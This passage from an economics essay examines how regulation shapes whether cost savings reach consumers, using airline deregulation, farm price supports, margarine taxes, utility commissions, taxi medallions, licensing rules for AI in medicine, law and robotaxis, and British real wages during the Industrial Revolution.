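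Airlines did not get rich on these fares because they couldn't compete on price and instead spent money on frequent flights, more legroom and better meals. In the early 1960s, planes on the California routes were more than 71 percent full, over 15 percentage points fuller than those of the big regulated airlines. By the early 1970s, the regulated airlines' planes were less than half full. A flight that costs $7,100 to run costs $100 a passenger with 71 people on board and $142 with 50. When the board raised fares to restore profits, airlines added flights until the profits disappeared. Employees also received some of the money. Studies of pay after 1978 suggest that regulation had raised airline wages by 10 to 15 percent.

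The board even encouraged new technology by refusing to let airlines with older, slower planes charge less, which pushed them all to buy new ones. But some of the new planes were faster without being cheaper to operate. The DC-7 cost 10 to 20 percent more to operate than its predecessor, and its one advantage was that it could cross the country nonstop.

### Fares after 1978

Congress phased out control of routes and fares with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Fares fell afterwards, but no faster than before. Borenstein and Rose report that inflation-adjusted revenue per passenger-mile fell by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before the act and 2.0 percent a year in the decade after it. Passengers had therefore been getting part of the savings from jets before deregulation, because regulated fares fell as costs did, although they started too high.

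A better test compares actual fares with those the board would have allowed. The government still updates the fare formula the board used in its last years, and in 2011 actual fares were about 26 percent below the formula fares, which saved passengers around $31 billion that year. However, the formula is based on planes flying 55 percent full, and in 2011 they were 83 percent full. If 80 percent of a flight's cost does not depend on the number of passengers, as Borenstein and Rose suppose for illustration, the fuller planes alone would lower the cost per passenger by 27 percent, enough to account for the whole gap.

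The saving is still real if competition filled the planes, but passengers gave up some comfort for part of it. Most seem to accept that trade. Levine noted that people were joining bird-watching societies to qualify for cheap charter flights to Europe. The formula may also understate the saving, because it includes efficiency gains that airlines might never have made under regulation. Morrison and Winston adjusted for both problems and, according to GAO, estimated that deregulation had lowered fares by an average of 22 percent between 1976 and 1993.

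Defenders of the board said that profits from long, busy routes paid for flights to small places. Levine doubted this because airlines that complained of losses on short routes kept running many flights a day on them. But travellers on short and quiet routes gained the least. Between 1980 and 2005, after inflation, the median fare fell 52 percent for trips of more than 1,500 miles but only 13 percent for trips of up to 250 miles. Some people on short routes probably pay more than they would have under the board.

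Congress protected small communities more directly by subsidising flights to them. In 2006 this cost $109 million for about 150 communities, or roughly $730,000 each. Levine cited estimates that regulation cost the public between $500 million and $3 billion a year in the 1970s. Even before adjusting for 30 years of inflation, the subsidy cost less than a quarter of the lowest estimate, though it pays for only minimal service.

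The argument that regulation kept airlines stable is harder to dismiss. Their profits were fairly steady under regulation, and airlines filed for bankruptcy 162 times in the roughly 27 years after it ended. Cheaper fares came partly at the expense of workers and retirees, who lost more than $5 billion in promised benefits when United and US Airways used bankruptcy to end their pension plans.

### Farm prices

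In the late 1930s an American farmer needed about 100 hours of work to grow 100 bushels of corn. Thirty years later, with tractors, better seed and more fertiliser, it took fewer than ten.

Cheaper production hurt many farmers because people can eat only so much. Suppose they buy 0.2 percent more food for each 1 percent fall in its price. A harvest 5 percent larger than usual then lowers the price by about 25 percent, and farmers' revenue falls by about 21 percent. Mechanisation can lower their revenue in the same way, but permanently rather than for one year.

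Governments kept food prices up long before tractors, as Britain did with its Corn Laws, but in 1933 the United States began to manage production itself. It paid farmers to plant less and lent them money against their crops at a guaranteed price. If the market price didn't rise, a farmer could hand over the crop instead of repaying the loan, so the government collected the surplus. In 1950 the Department of Agriculture bought 239,000 pounds of butter in one week to hold the wholesale price at 60 cents a pound, adding to a stock of 86 million pounds, according to Time's *Butter Fingers*. The government also set quotas on how much tobacco each farm could sell. Congress ended these in 2004, and the price of tobacco leaf fell by roughly a fifth.

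The OECD measures price support by comparing domestic farm prices with world prices. In 54 countries between 2022 and 2024, policies that kept prices up gave farmers $334 billion a year, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2025* (2025). Some governments, mainly those of India and Argentina, hold prices down instead. Together, the two kinds of policy cost consumers $249 billion a year, according to the OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025). Food aid and similar spending returned $105 billion of this. The remaining $144 billion equalled 3.2 percent of what consumers spent on food, valued at the prices farmers receive.

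This is a small part of the cost of living. If farmers receive a fifth of the shop price, a 3.2 percent rise in farm prices adds about 0.6 percent to the food bill. A household that spends 13 percent of its budget on food, like the average American one, would lose less than 0.1 percent of its budget. But some countries are far from the average. *Las ayudas a la agricultura subieron casi un 15% en dos años* (Ruíz Simón, 2026) gives the latest OECD figures for support of all kinds, including payments from taxpayers. This support made up 52 percent of farmers' gross receipts in Iceland and more than 40 percent in Norway, Switzerland and South Korea, compared with 17.4 percent in the European Union and 8 percent in the United States.

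Price support across the 54 countries fell from 11.4 percent of farm receipts in 2000–2002 to 6.7 percent in 2022–2024. Total support of all kinds has recently grown again, to more than $950 billion in 2025, nearly 15 percent above 2023, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026). In emerging economies the increase came mostly from measures that raise prices. Farm productivity growth has slowed from 1.8 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.8 percent between 2014 and 2023. At the slower rate, the net cost of 3.2 percent cancels about four years of productivity growth.

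### Stable supply and farm incomes

Farmers have good reason to want protection from a 25 percent fall in prices. *Rethinking the regulation of agricultural markets* (2026), by European Coordination Via Campesina, a federation of small farmers' groups, argues that farmers cannot risk switching to sustainable methods unless prices cover their costs. It also says that guaranteed milk prices combined with limits on supply do not necessarily cost consumers more. That is possible if dairies and supermarkets have enough market power to keep the savings when farm prices fall. But the OECD figures suggest that price support as a whole costs consumers money.

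A price floor set well below the usual price protects farmers in bad years and costs shoppers little the rest of the time. Many price supports are set far higher than stability requires and keep prices above world levels year after year.

Price floors are also a clumsy way to help poor farmers. If a floor adds $1 to the price of a bushel, a farm that sells 100,000 bushels gains $100,000 and one that sells 2,000 gains $2,000. Higher prices also burden poor families more, because they spend a larger share of their income on food. Replacing price floors with other subsidies does not always help. The OECD cites research showing that only 25 percent of spending on subsidies for inputs such as fertiliser becomes extra farm income, because much of the rest goes to the companies that sell the inputs. Payments tied to a farmer's income or to a bad harvest would help poor farmers and protect others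 from sudden losses at a lower cost to shoppers, but taxpayers would have to fund them.

### Margarine

American butter producers had protection from a cheaper product decades before the government began to support their prices. Margarine, a French invention, reached the United States in the 1870s. Factories made it from animal fat and later from vegetable oil. Congress taxed it at 2 cents a pound in 1886. William Price of Wisconsin, who backed the tax, wanted a rate high enough to "utterly destroy the manufacture", according to Gallup's *Americans Favored Margarine Tax Repeal in 1948*.

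In 1902 Congress raised the tax on margarine with added yellow colouring to 10 cents and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent. The Senate Finance Committee's *Repealing the Taxes on Oleomargarine* says the difference was meant to regulate competition with butter. In 1931 Congress extended the higher rate to all yellow margarine, including margarine that was naturally yellow.

In Minneapolis and St. Paul in 1916, good margarine cost 26 cents a pound and good butter 40, according to MNopedia, an encyclopedia of Minnesota. A 10-cent tax would have taken most of the 14-cent saving, but shoppers could avoid it by buying white margarine and dyeing it at home. Many families did so, despite the time and mess. Federal margarine taxes were expected to raise only $16 million in total in 1949. Minnesota effectively banned yellow margarine and in 1933 put its own 10-cent tax on the white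 kind, which left poorer families without a cheap way around the rules.

Supporters of the tax on margarine said dealers were selling it as butter, at butter prices. This fraud did happen, but a clear label prevents it without making margarine more expensive. When Congress repealed the tax in 1950, it kept rules on labels and packaging, with fines of up to $5,000 a day.

By then 76 percent of Americans favoured repeal in Gallup's polling. Public opinion probably mattered less than the switch to vegetable oil, which gave soybean and cotton growers a reason to oppose dairy farmers. After the repeal, sixteen states still banned yellow margarine and six still taxed it, but margarine overtook butter in 1957, according to American Heritage's *The Lower-Priced Spread*. The price floor for butter must have helped by making margarine even cheaper by comparison. Canada was stricter for longer. *If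 It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999) explains the rules in both countries by the influence of interest groups, and reports that Quebec still banned yellow margarine at the end of the century.

### Electricity and the natural monopoly

Price controls can also pass savings on to customers. Two electricity companies on the same street would need two sets of wires, so one company can usually serve everyone more cheaply. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Without regulation, the monopolist in the earlier example cuts its price only from 70 to 60 when its cost falls from 40 to 20. If a regulator kept the price equal to cost, the price would fall from 40 to 20 and customers would get the whole saving.

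American cities first tried to control electricity companies through the franchises that let them string wires. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York set up powerful state commissions. The Cato Institute's *Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* describes how Wisconsin's commission could fix rates, keep out rivals and approve new power stations. Nearly thirty states created commissions between 1907 and 1922. Meanwhile, larger generators were making power cheaper. Households paid about 7.5 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1920 and under 4 cents in 1940, a fall of about a quarter after adjusting for the drop in other prices.

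It is much less clear that the commissions deserve credit. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without them and concluded that regulation had made little difference. But Chicago Booth's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* points out that their estimates imply regulation cut prices by about a fourth and raised output by over half, though later work superseded these results. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that the states that regulated early had lower prices and profits beforehand, and that both rose afterwards. Giberson, in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, places Jarrell's work among studies that treat regulation as a way for companies to create monopoly profits.

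Lyon and Wilson found that electric companies became less inclined to invest when states took over regulation from cities. State commissions could have had the opposite effect by protecting investors. A city can force down a company's rates once the company has paid for wires it can't move, and that risk may make it hesitate to build them. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* concludes that regulated firms' influence over the commissions outweighed any protection for investors.

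The commissions did not stop falling costs from reaching customers, but there is little evidence that they sped this up. A company that can recover all its costs has little reason to reduce them, and a commission needs the company's own figures to know what those costs are. Airline regulation also started with limits on high fares. The 1934 law addressed maximum rates and excess profits, and the board gained power over minimum fares only in 1938.

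### Why such rules last

In his 1975 paper *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Gordon Tullock explained how a rule can survive even when its current beneficiaries gain almost nothing from it. If a limit on taxis lets the owner of each licence earn an extra $10,000 a year, a buyer who wants a 5 percent return will pay $200,000 for one. The first owner sells the licence and keeps the $200,000. The new owner earns only an ordinary return on the purchase, but would lose the whole $200,000 if the city ended the limit. Passengers keep paying high fares, even though the first owner may have left the business decades ago.

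New York's taxi licences, known as medallions, show how expensive the right to operate can become. The city issued the first ones in 1937 for $10, and during the Second World War many drivers handed them back to avoid the $10 renewal fee, according to a New York Times report quoted in the Reason Foundation's *The Social Cost of Taxi Regulation*. At the peak of the market in 2014, a medallion sold for more than $1 million. The Robert Schalkenbach Foundation reports that many buyers were drivers who had borrowed the money. Easy loans probably pushed the price higher than the limit on medallions alone would have. The city also benefited from keeping medallions scarce, since it made $855 million by selling them between 2004 and 2014.

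The price of New York taxi medallions collapsed even though the city never repealed its limit on their number. Companies such as Uber let drivers without medallions carry passengers who booked by phone, and robotaxis may take more of the business. At an auction of sixteen medallions in 2019, three sold for under $140,000 and nobody bid on the rest. Suska (2016), in *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing*, argues that owners have no good legal claim to compensation. But many bought in good faith under rules that the city wrote and profited from, which is a decent moral argument for helping them.

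Dairy quotas in Canada work in a similar way. Price support also helps farmers less than it seems to, because it makes farmland more expensive and young farmers have to take on more debt to buy it. Ending the support would then ruin some of the farmers it was supposed to protect.

Phasing a limit out slowly does not solve the problem. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, asks who would buy an asset that is certain to lose value. He describes a partial solution from Dublin, where the city gave existing taxi operators new licences that they could sell to newcomers.

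The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour calls the trap a bit of a puzzle in *No transitional gains traps?* (2012). One reason to find it puzzling is that everyone could gain from a buyout. In the example at the start of this section, a quota costs buyers 1,400 a year and gives its owners 1,200, so buyers could compensate the owners in full and still be 200 a year better off. Congress did something like this for tobacco, in a buyout that paid about $10 billion to quota owners and growers. Buyouts are rare, perhaps because each buyer loses too little to organise one. Buyouts may also encourage other industries to ask for privileges that the public will later have to buy back.

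The airlines were an exception. Levine predicted in 1976 that deregulation would not happen soon, because airlines, aircraft makers and members of Congress all had too much at stake. Congress passed it two years later. Borenstein and Rose find no entirely satisfying explanation, though they credit Senator Edward Kennedy's hearings and the economist Alfred Kahn, who relaxed the rules as chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board. It may have helped that airlines had less to lose than a taxi owner with a million-dollar medallion, because they had already spent most of the revenue from high fares on flying half-empty planes.

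## Rules on AI in medicine, law and transport

Doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers need a licence to work. Legislators wrote the licensing rules for people, but they now also limit what software may do and affect what customers pay for it. AI can write a doctor's notes, draft a lawsuit and drive passengers around Los Angeles. Customers have so far received little of the saving, and licensing explains only part of this.

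### What licences do to prices and quality

Occupational licensing can raise the price of a service by keeping sellers out or by improving the work. To separate these effects, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages but reduced employment. Customers were willing to pay more for the work, which offset 80 percent of the higher price. If a licence adds $10 to a bill, for example, customers get about $8 in extra value and lose $2. Workers bear 70 percent of the total loss, because their higher wages make up for only 60 percent of what a licence costs them.

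These estimates use what customers will pay as a proxy for quality, but some customers may pay more just because a certificate reassures them. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* adds that the estimates are of little use for medicine and law, because every state licenses doctors and lawyers.

Other research on licensing is mixed. The sociologist Beth Redbird found in 2017 that licensing did not raise wages overall, which casts doubt on the idea that it makes workers scarce. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century cut deaths among mothers by 6 to 7 percent. But when Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home repairs, stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. A woman giving birth in 1920 could not judge a midwife's hygiene as easily as a homeowner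 can check whether a tap still leaks. Licences are probably most useful where customers can't judge the work and mistakes are permanent, as in much of medicine.

### Who may treat a patient

AI tools now take notes during consultations, suggest billing codes and fill in insurers' forms. Chatbots answer patients' medical questions and propose treatments. But state laws reserve diagnosis and prescribing for licensed clinicians, and the Food and Drug Administration must clear much of the software that detects disease. Courts can hold a doctor liable for following a program's bad advice. Insurers generally pay only when a licensed clinician bills them. The rules on practice and payment affect the price most, because even a program with federal clearance can't treat patients by itself or bill for treatment.

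The closest precedent is the regulation of nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can do much of a family doctor's work. Some states let them practise independently and others require a doctor's involvement. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent, with no evidence of an effect on quality or safety. Nurse practitioners earned more where they had more independence, while doctors earned less, presumably because the two compete for some of the same work.

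David Chan and Yiqun Chen found less favourable results for nurse practitioners in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. The nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 percent longer than doctors' patients and had 20 percent more preventable hospital stays in the following month. Both studies may be right, because a healthy child's check-up is much simpler than an emergency, and a rule that makes sense for one kind of care can waste money in another.

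Software could lower prices by much more than nurse practitioners do, because it can provide an extra consultation for almost nothing. In January 2026 Utah began letting a company called Doctronic use software to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, at $4 per renewal. Doctors checked only the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. A consultation with a doctor costs far more than $4, so the prescribing rule seems to have accounted for much of the price of a renewal. But renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is much easier than diagnosing a new illness.

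Two lawsuits against OpenAI allege the kind of harm that rules on AI in medicine are meant to prevent. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They call this practising medicine without a licence. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that bad advice from ChatGPT made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Two allegations can't show how often chatbots harm people or how often they send someone to hospital in time.

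If courts made AI companies pay for harm their systems cause, the companies would add the expected cost to their prices. If one consultation in a million led to a payment of $5 million, that would add $5 to the price of each consultation, which would still be far cheaper than a visit to a doctor. Liability becomes a much bigger obstacle if nobody can estimate the risk, since insurers may then refuse to cover it.

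### How AI raised medical bills

American insurers usually pay doctors more for a complicated visit than for a simple one, and pay hospitals more for sicker patients. The medical notes have to justify the higher payment. Busy doctors leave things out, so software that records everything can raise the bill for the same treatment.

In a survey cited in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), every large health system had adopted AI for documentation, although Andreessen had expected regulation to keep AI out of health care. These tools, known as scribes, have become very cheap. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) note in *Policy brief* that one company gives its scribe to American doctors for free.

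The best evidence on billing comes from a University of California, San Francisco study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units, the units insurers use to measure a doctor's work. This was worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's rates. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims.

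Most of the 1.81-unit increase probably came from treating more people. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit. Physicians in the sample averaged roughly seven to ten visits a week, so higher billing per visit would explain at most about 0.4 units of the increase. The estimates are imprecise, though, and physicians chose whether to use the tool.

Medical spending can rise because of extra visits or higher bills, but only higher bills cancel a saving. Suppose a clinic has 100 visits a month at $100 each. If an AI scribe gives its doctors time for ten more visits, spending rises from $10,000 to $11,000, and more people get care at the same price. If the clinic instead bills $110 for each of the original 100 visits, spending also rises to $11,000, but patients get nothing extra. Total spending can also rise while every treatment gets cheaper. If AI cut the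 price of a visit to $50 and the number of visits tripled, spending would reach $15,000.

Some health systems report larger effects. PHTI describes one that gained $1,004 per provider a month, about four times the San Francisco figure, but the number comes from a report on a scribe company's own product. Dai and colleagues mention a Texas cancer practice where scribes raised recorded diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit, though many of those patients may have had the extra conditions all along.

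Insurers think the main effect of AI is higher bills. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, found that inpatient costs per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024. It attributed a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding without more care. It also linked about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide to AI-enabled coding. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*, reports the association's newer estimate of $942 million over two years. Even the larger figure is less than 0.1 percent of annual American health spending, which exceeds $5 trillion.

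The association's most persuasive example is anaemia after childbirth. HFMA, a group for health care finance managers, reports that this diagnosis rose from 4 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions between 2022 and early 2025 at the hospitals where it grew fastest. At hospitals with slow growth, it rose from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. The first group started lower, so some of its increase may have been overdue. But its rate rose well past the second group's while blood transfusions stayed about the same. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise, which found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria.

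The American Hospital Association rejects the accusation. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to older, sicker patients and changes in coding rules, and reports that a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose about 5 percent from 2019 to 2024. But hospitals calculate that measure from diagnosis codes, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals recorded more diagnoses. The association's criticism of insurers' own conduct is stronger. A federal advisory commission reported in 2025 that aggressive coding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to the private insurers that run Medicare plans.

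Insurers have started to use software against the higher bills. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically cut many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly justify the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. This can cut payments to a small clinic without a scribe, even though its bills never rose. Insurers and providers have also automated prior authorization, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve treatment in advance. PHTI puts the cost of each request at $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the provider. If AI halves these costs but the two sides exchange twice as many messages, neither saves money. PHTI found no evidence yet that the average cost per claim had fallen.

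The consulting firm PwC expects employers' medical costs to rise 9 percent in 2027. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that PwC lists AI documentation among the largest causes. Labour and supplies still account for more of the increase, according to Fortune. Insurers and Medicare could let doctors keep the software but pay less for each billing code as doctors bill, on average, for higher-paying codes. That would probably do more than any change in licensing to turn cheaper paperwork into lower bills.

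### Legal advice

In October 2026 Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal, which reviews contracts, drafts documents and tracks obligations. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant in five months to expand into legal work. States generally forbid non-lawyers to give legal advice or represent someone else (the unauthorised practice of law), and most also forbid them to own law firms. An AI company can therefore sell tools to lawyers with little legal risk, but advising the public is much riskier.

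Much of the saving from AI in legal work reaches law firms first. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends five hours on a contract, for $1,500. If AI reduces the work to one hour, an honest hourly bill is $300. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee can keep asking for $1,500 until a rival offers less, and the rules exclude rivals who aren't lawyers. Alabama's bar has told lawyers to be open with clients about their use of AI so that they don't inflate their bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. A client who can't tell how long the work took has to trust the lawyer to follow this advice.

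People may represent themselves in court, and those who do can now get help for the price of a chatbot. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. Danco thinks people might use ten times as much legal help if it were cheap. Someone who could never afford a lawyer gains a lot from cheaper help, but a price index for lawyers' services would not show that gain.

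More lawsuits also mean more work for those who must answer them. In the case Kalish describes, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in 2024 and later asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had been "gaslighting" her. Nippon alleges that she then fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce two lawsuits and more than 60 filings, one of which contained a made-up citation. Nippon is suing OpenAI, partly for the unauthorised practice of law. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. The case was still pending in October 2026.

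Illinois has two laws limiting who can provide legal services. The older one dates from the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1841 the state's supreme court described such limits as protection for clients against "pretenders". The second, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services, and was passed after companies had begun to compete with lawyers for paperwork. Nippon is suing OpenAI under the older law, although the newer one fits the company better. If Nippon wins, AI companies may stop their chatbots from drafting legal documents, which would harm people who have no other help as well as those who misuse the chatbots.

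Utah and Arizona have relaxed their rules on legal services the most. In 2020 Utah's supreme court began letting approved companies offer legal services under supervision, even if non-lawyers owned them or software did some of the work. Arizona ended its ban on non-lawyer ownership in 2021 and has since licensed more than 100 such firms. Fewer than one in a thousand services in Utah's programme led to a complaint of harm, though complaints may miss problems that clients never discover, such as a badly written will. Stanford researchers found in 2022 that most of the new businesses still relied on lawyers. Utah later restricted its programme and many companies left. There is no good evidence on how either reform affected prices. Arizona changed who may own a law firm more than who may give advice, so its experience is little guide to what would happen if software could do the work alone.

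In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved an AI-based law firm, Garfield, in 2025, and the firm has since won in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Garfield helps small businesses recover debts and launched with reminder letters for £2. Its software may not suggest case law, because AI systems tend to invent citations. Human solicitors remain responsible for the work, but they don't have to write every letter.

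American regulators can also punish bad legal software without banning it. The Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 because it had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's. Such penalties let honest companies keep offering cheap advice, but they come only after some customers have relied on bad advice.

### Driverless taxis

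Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and other American cities. *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 cars. Robotaxis account for about 15 percent of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to YipitData estimates that Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*.

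Rules on driverless taxis vary by US state. California allows the taxis but requires each company to get several permits. Tesla did not have them by early 2026, so its cars there still carried a human driver. New York's rules required a person at the wheel, and in February 2026 its governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. Vehicles without a steering wheel, such as those made by Amazon's Zoox, also need an exemption from federal safety standards, and federal law has long capped exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

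Fares have not fallen much even where the cars are legal. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected these averages in the San Francisco area:

| Company | Spring 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

Waymo's premium over Uber shrank from 31 percent to 13 percent, mostly because Uber became more expensive. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported in August that Zoox rides could cost more than an Uber. Tesla's fares averaged $8.17 in Obi's second survey, but its cars still had a person in them, so the low fares can't have come from saving on labour.

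San Francisco and Los Angeles allow driverless cars, so a ban can't explain high fares there. A company with too few cars to serve everyone who wants a ride has little reason to undercut Uber, whatever a trip costs to provide. It also has to pay for the vehicles, remote support staff and years of research. In June 2026 Waymo launched a $29.99 monthly subscription in three cities, with priority matching and a 10 percent credit on rides (Popa 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). A passenger would have to spend about $300 a month, or 15 average rides, to earn the fee back in credits. Priority is worth selling only if other customers have to wait, so cars still seem to be scarce.

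Competition from robotaxis could also lower the fares of human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other changes in the city could also explain these declines. If drivers eventually accept lower pay per trip, passengers who never take a robotaxi may benefit too, at the drivers' expense.

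If every robotaxi had to carry an attendant paid $20 an hour, and each car made two trips an hour, the attendant would add $10 to the cost of each trip, about half of Waymo's average fare. If the same person could watch 20 cars from an office, the added cost would fall to 50 cents a trip.

Road safety is a strong reason for some regulation. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding video of the crash. Waymo's record looks much better. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death over that distance, so there is too little data yet to conclude much about fatal crashes. Because Waymo did the study itself, there is also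 good reason to require it to report every crash to an independent regulator.

### Distinguishing safety from protection

Almost every rule that protects sellers also has a safety argument behind it, so the argument alone reveals little. One can compare the cost of a rule with the harm it prevents:

cost per harm prevented = increase in price per service ÷ harm prevented per service

Suppose the attendant adds $10 to a five-mile robotaxi trip, and the car is as dangerous as an average American driver. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, or one for every 17 million such trips. Even if attendants prevented every death, each life saved would cost about $167 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $14 million when it assesses safety rules. Preventing injuries would add to the benefit, but counting only deaths, the attendant would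 be worth the money only if the car were about twelve times as dangerous as a human driver. A new system might be that dangerous, so an attendant makes sense in early tests, but much less so once the system has driven millions of miles safely.

For most services, nobody knows how much harm a rule prevents, and the best evidence comes from places that change it. If prices fall and patients do no worse, as happened with well-child visits by nurse practitioners, the old rule was probably protecting sellers. If more patients end up in hospital, the rule was preventing some harm. AI should be compared with what people would do without it. A chatbot that gives worse advice than a good lawyer can still help a tenant who would have faced eviction alone, but it does harm if it persuades someone to fire a good lawyer.

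The details of a rule also help show whether it is meant for safety or to protect existing sellers. A safety rule should apply to existing sellers as well as new ones. It should also be hard to replace with a cheaper measure, unlike the tax on margarine, which was replaced by labels. Support from the sellers a rule protects is weaker evidence. Lawyers who borrowed heavily to qualify, for example, will oppose cheaper competition whether or not it is safe, because it would lower their fees and leave them with the debt. Tullock called this the transitional gains trap.

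Some rules prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that could justify ending them. If a doctor has to approve every decision, regulators never see how the software performs by itself. In Utah, doctors stopped approving every prescription renewal after the early ones, so the state can compare results before and after the change.

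## Taxes, food prices and rents in Britain's Industrial Revolution

Between about 1770 and 1870, British households faced most of these effects at once. Machines made cloth far cheaper, but a tariff kept grain expensive, the government taxed goods from soap to newspapers, and rents rose as workers moved into towns. After more than a century of study, economic historians still disagree about how much workers gained.

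The largest savings were in cotton. According to figures published in the 1880s by the cotton broker Thomas Ellison, a pound of medium yarn cost 16 shillings in 1779 and 1 shilling 2½ pence in 1830 (12 pence made a shilling). Excluding the raw cotton, the price of spinning it fell 96 percent, from 14 shillings to about 7 pence. Cloth took longer to get cheaper because power looms spread decades after spinning machines. Exported cotton cloth averaged about a shilling a yard in 1820 and under 4 pence in 1860.

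Hundreds of mills competed, so buyers received most of the saving, but for much of this period more than half of Britain's cotton goods went to buyers abroad. At home, printed cottons carried a duty of 3½ pence a square yard until 1831. Because the duty was a fixed amount, it raised the price of the cheapest prints by the largest percentage. It added 29 percent to the price of cloth worth a shilling a yard, and 50 percent once the same cloth cost 7 pence.

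Even untaxed cotton could not save a worker much money. *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010* (Clark 2011) gives a price index for England in which food makes up 49 percent of spending from 1820 and clothing and bedding 12 percent. Cotton cloth is only 7 percent of the clothing group, so it is less than 1 percent of all spending. At that weight, a fall in its price from a shilling a yard to 4 pence lowers the cost of living by about 1 percent. The true effect was somewhat larger, because the index counts finished clothes separately and some of those contained cotton.

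### Three estimates of real wages

A real wage is pay adjusted for the cost of living. Charles Feinstein's 1998 estimate of real wages is the best-known pessimistic one, and Clark's is the best-known optimistic one. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) compares Feinstein's wage estimates with the growth of output per worker. Clark's figures are decade averages, so comparisons with them are approximate.

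| Measure | Change, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | +12% |
| Real earnings, Clark (1780s to 1840s) | +49% |

If Feinstein is right, workers received about a quarter of the growth in output per worker. On Clark's figures they kept up with it.

Part of the difference comes from pay. Clark's average wage rises 9 percent more than Feinstein's between the 1770s and the 1860s, mainly because the two use very different farm wages for 1795 to 1815. The remaining difference of roughly 20 percent must come from prices.

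Clark combines prices by multiplying them together, each raised to the power of its share of spending:

index = (price of food)^0.49 × (price of lodging)^0.11 × (price of clothing)^0.12 × …

The weight given to rent matters in such a formula. Clark gives lodging 5 percent up to 1819 and 11 percent afterwards, because rents rose much more than other prices as towns grew. If rents doubled and other prices stayed the same, the index would rise 3.5 percent with the lower weight and 7.9 percent with the higher one. Clark measured rents from new lettings, while Feinstein used the assessed value of all property. Allen points out that both series rise by about the same amount between 1770 and 1860, but that rents on new lettings rise sooner. The choice of rent measure therefore affects the timing of the increase in workers' costs more than its size.

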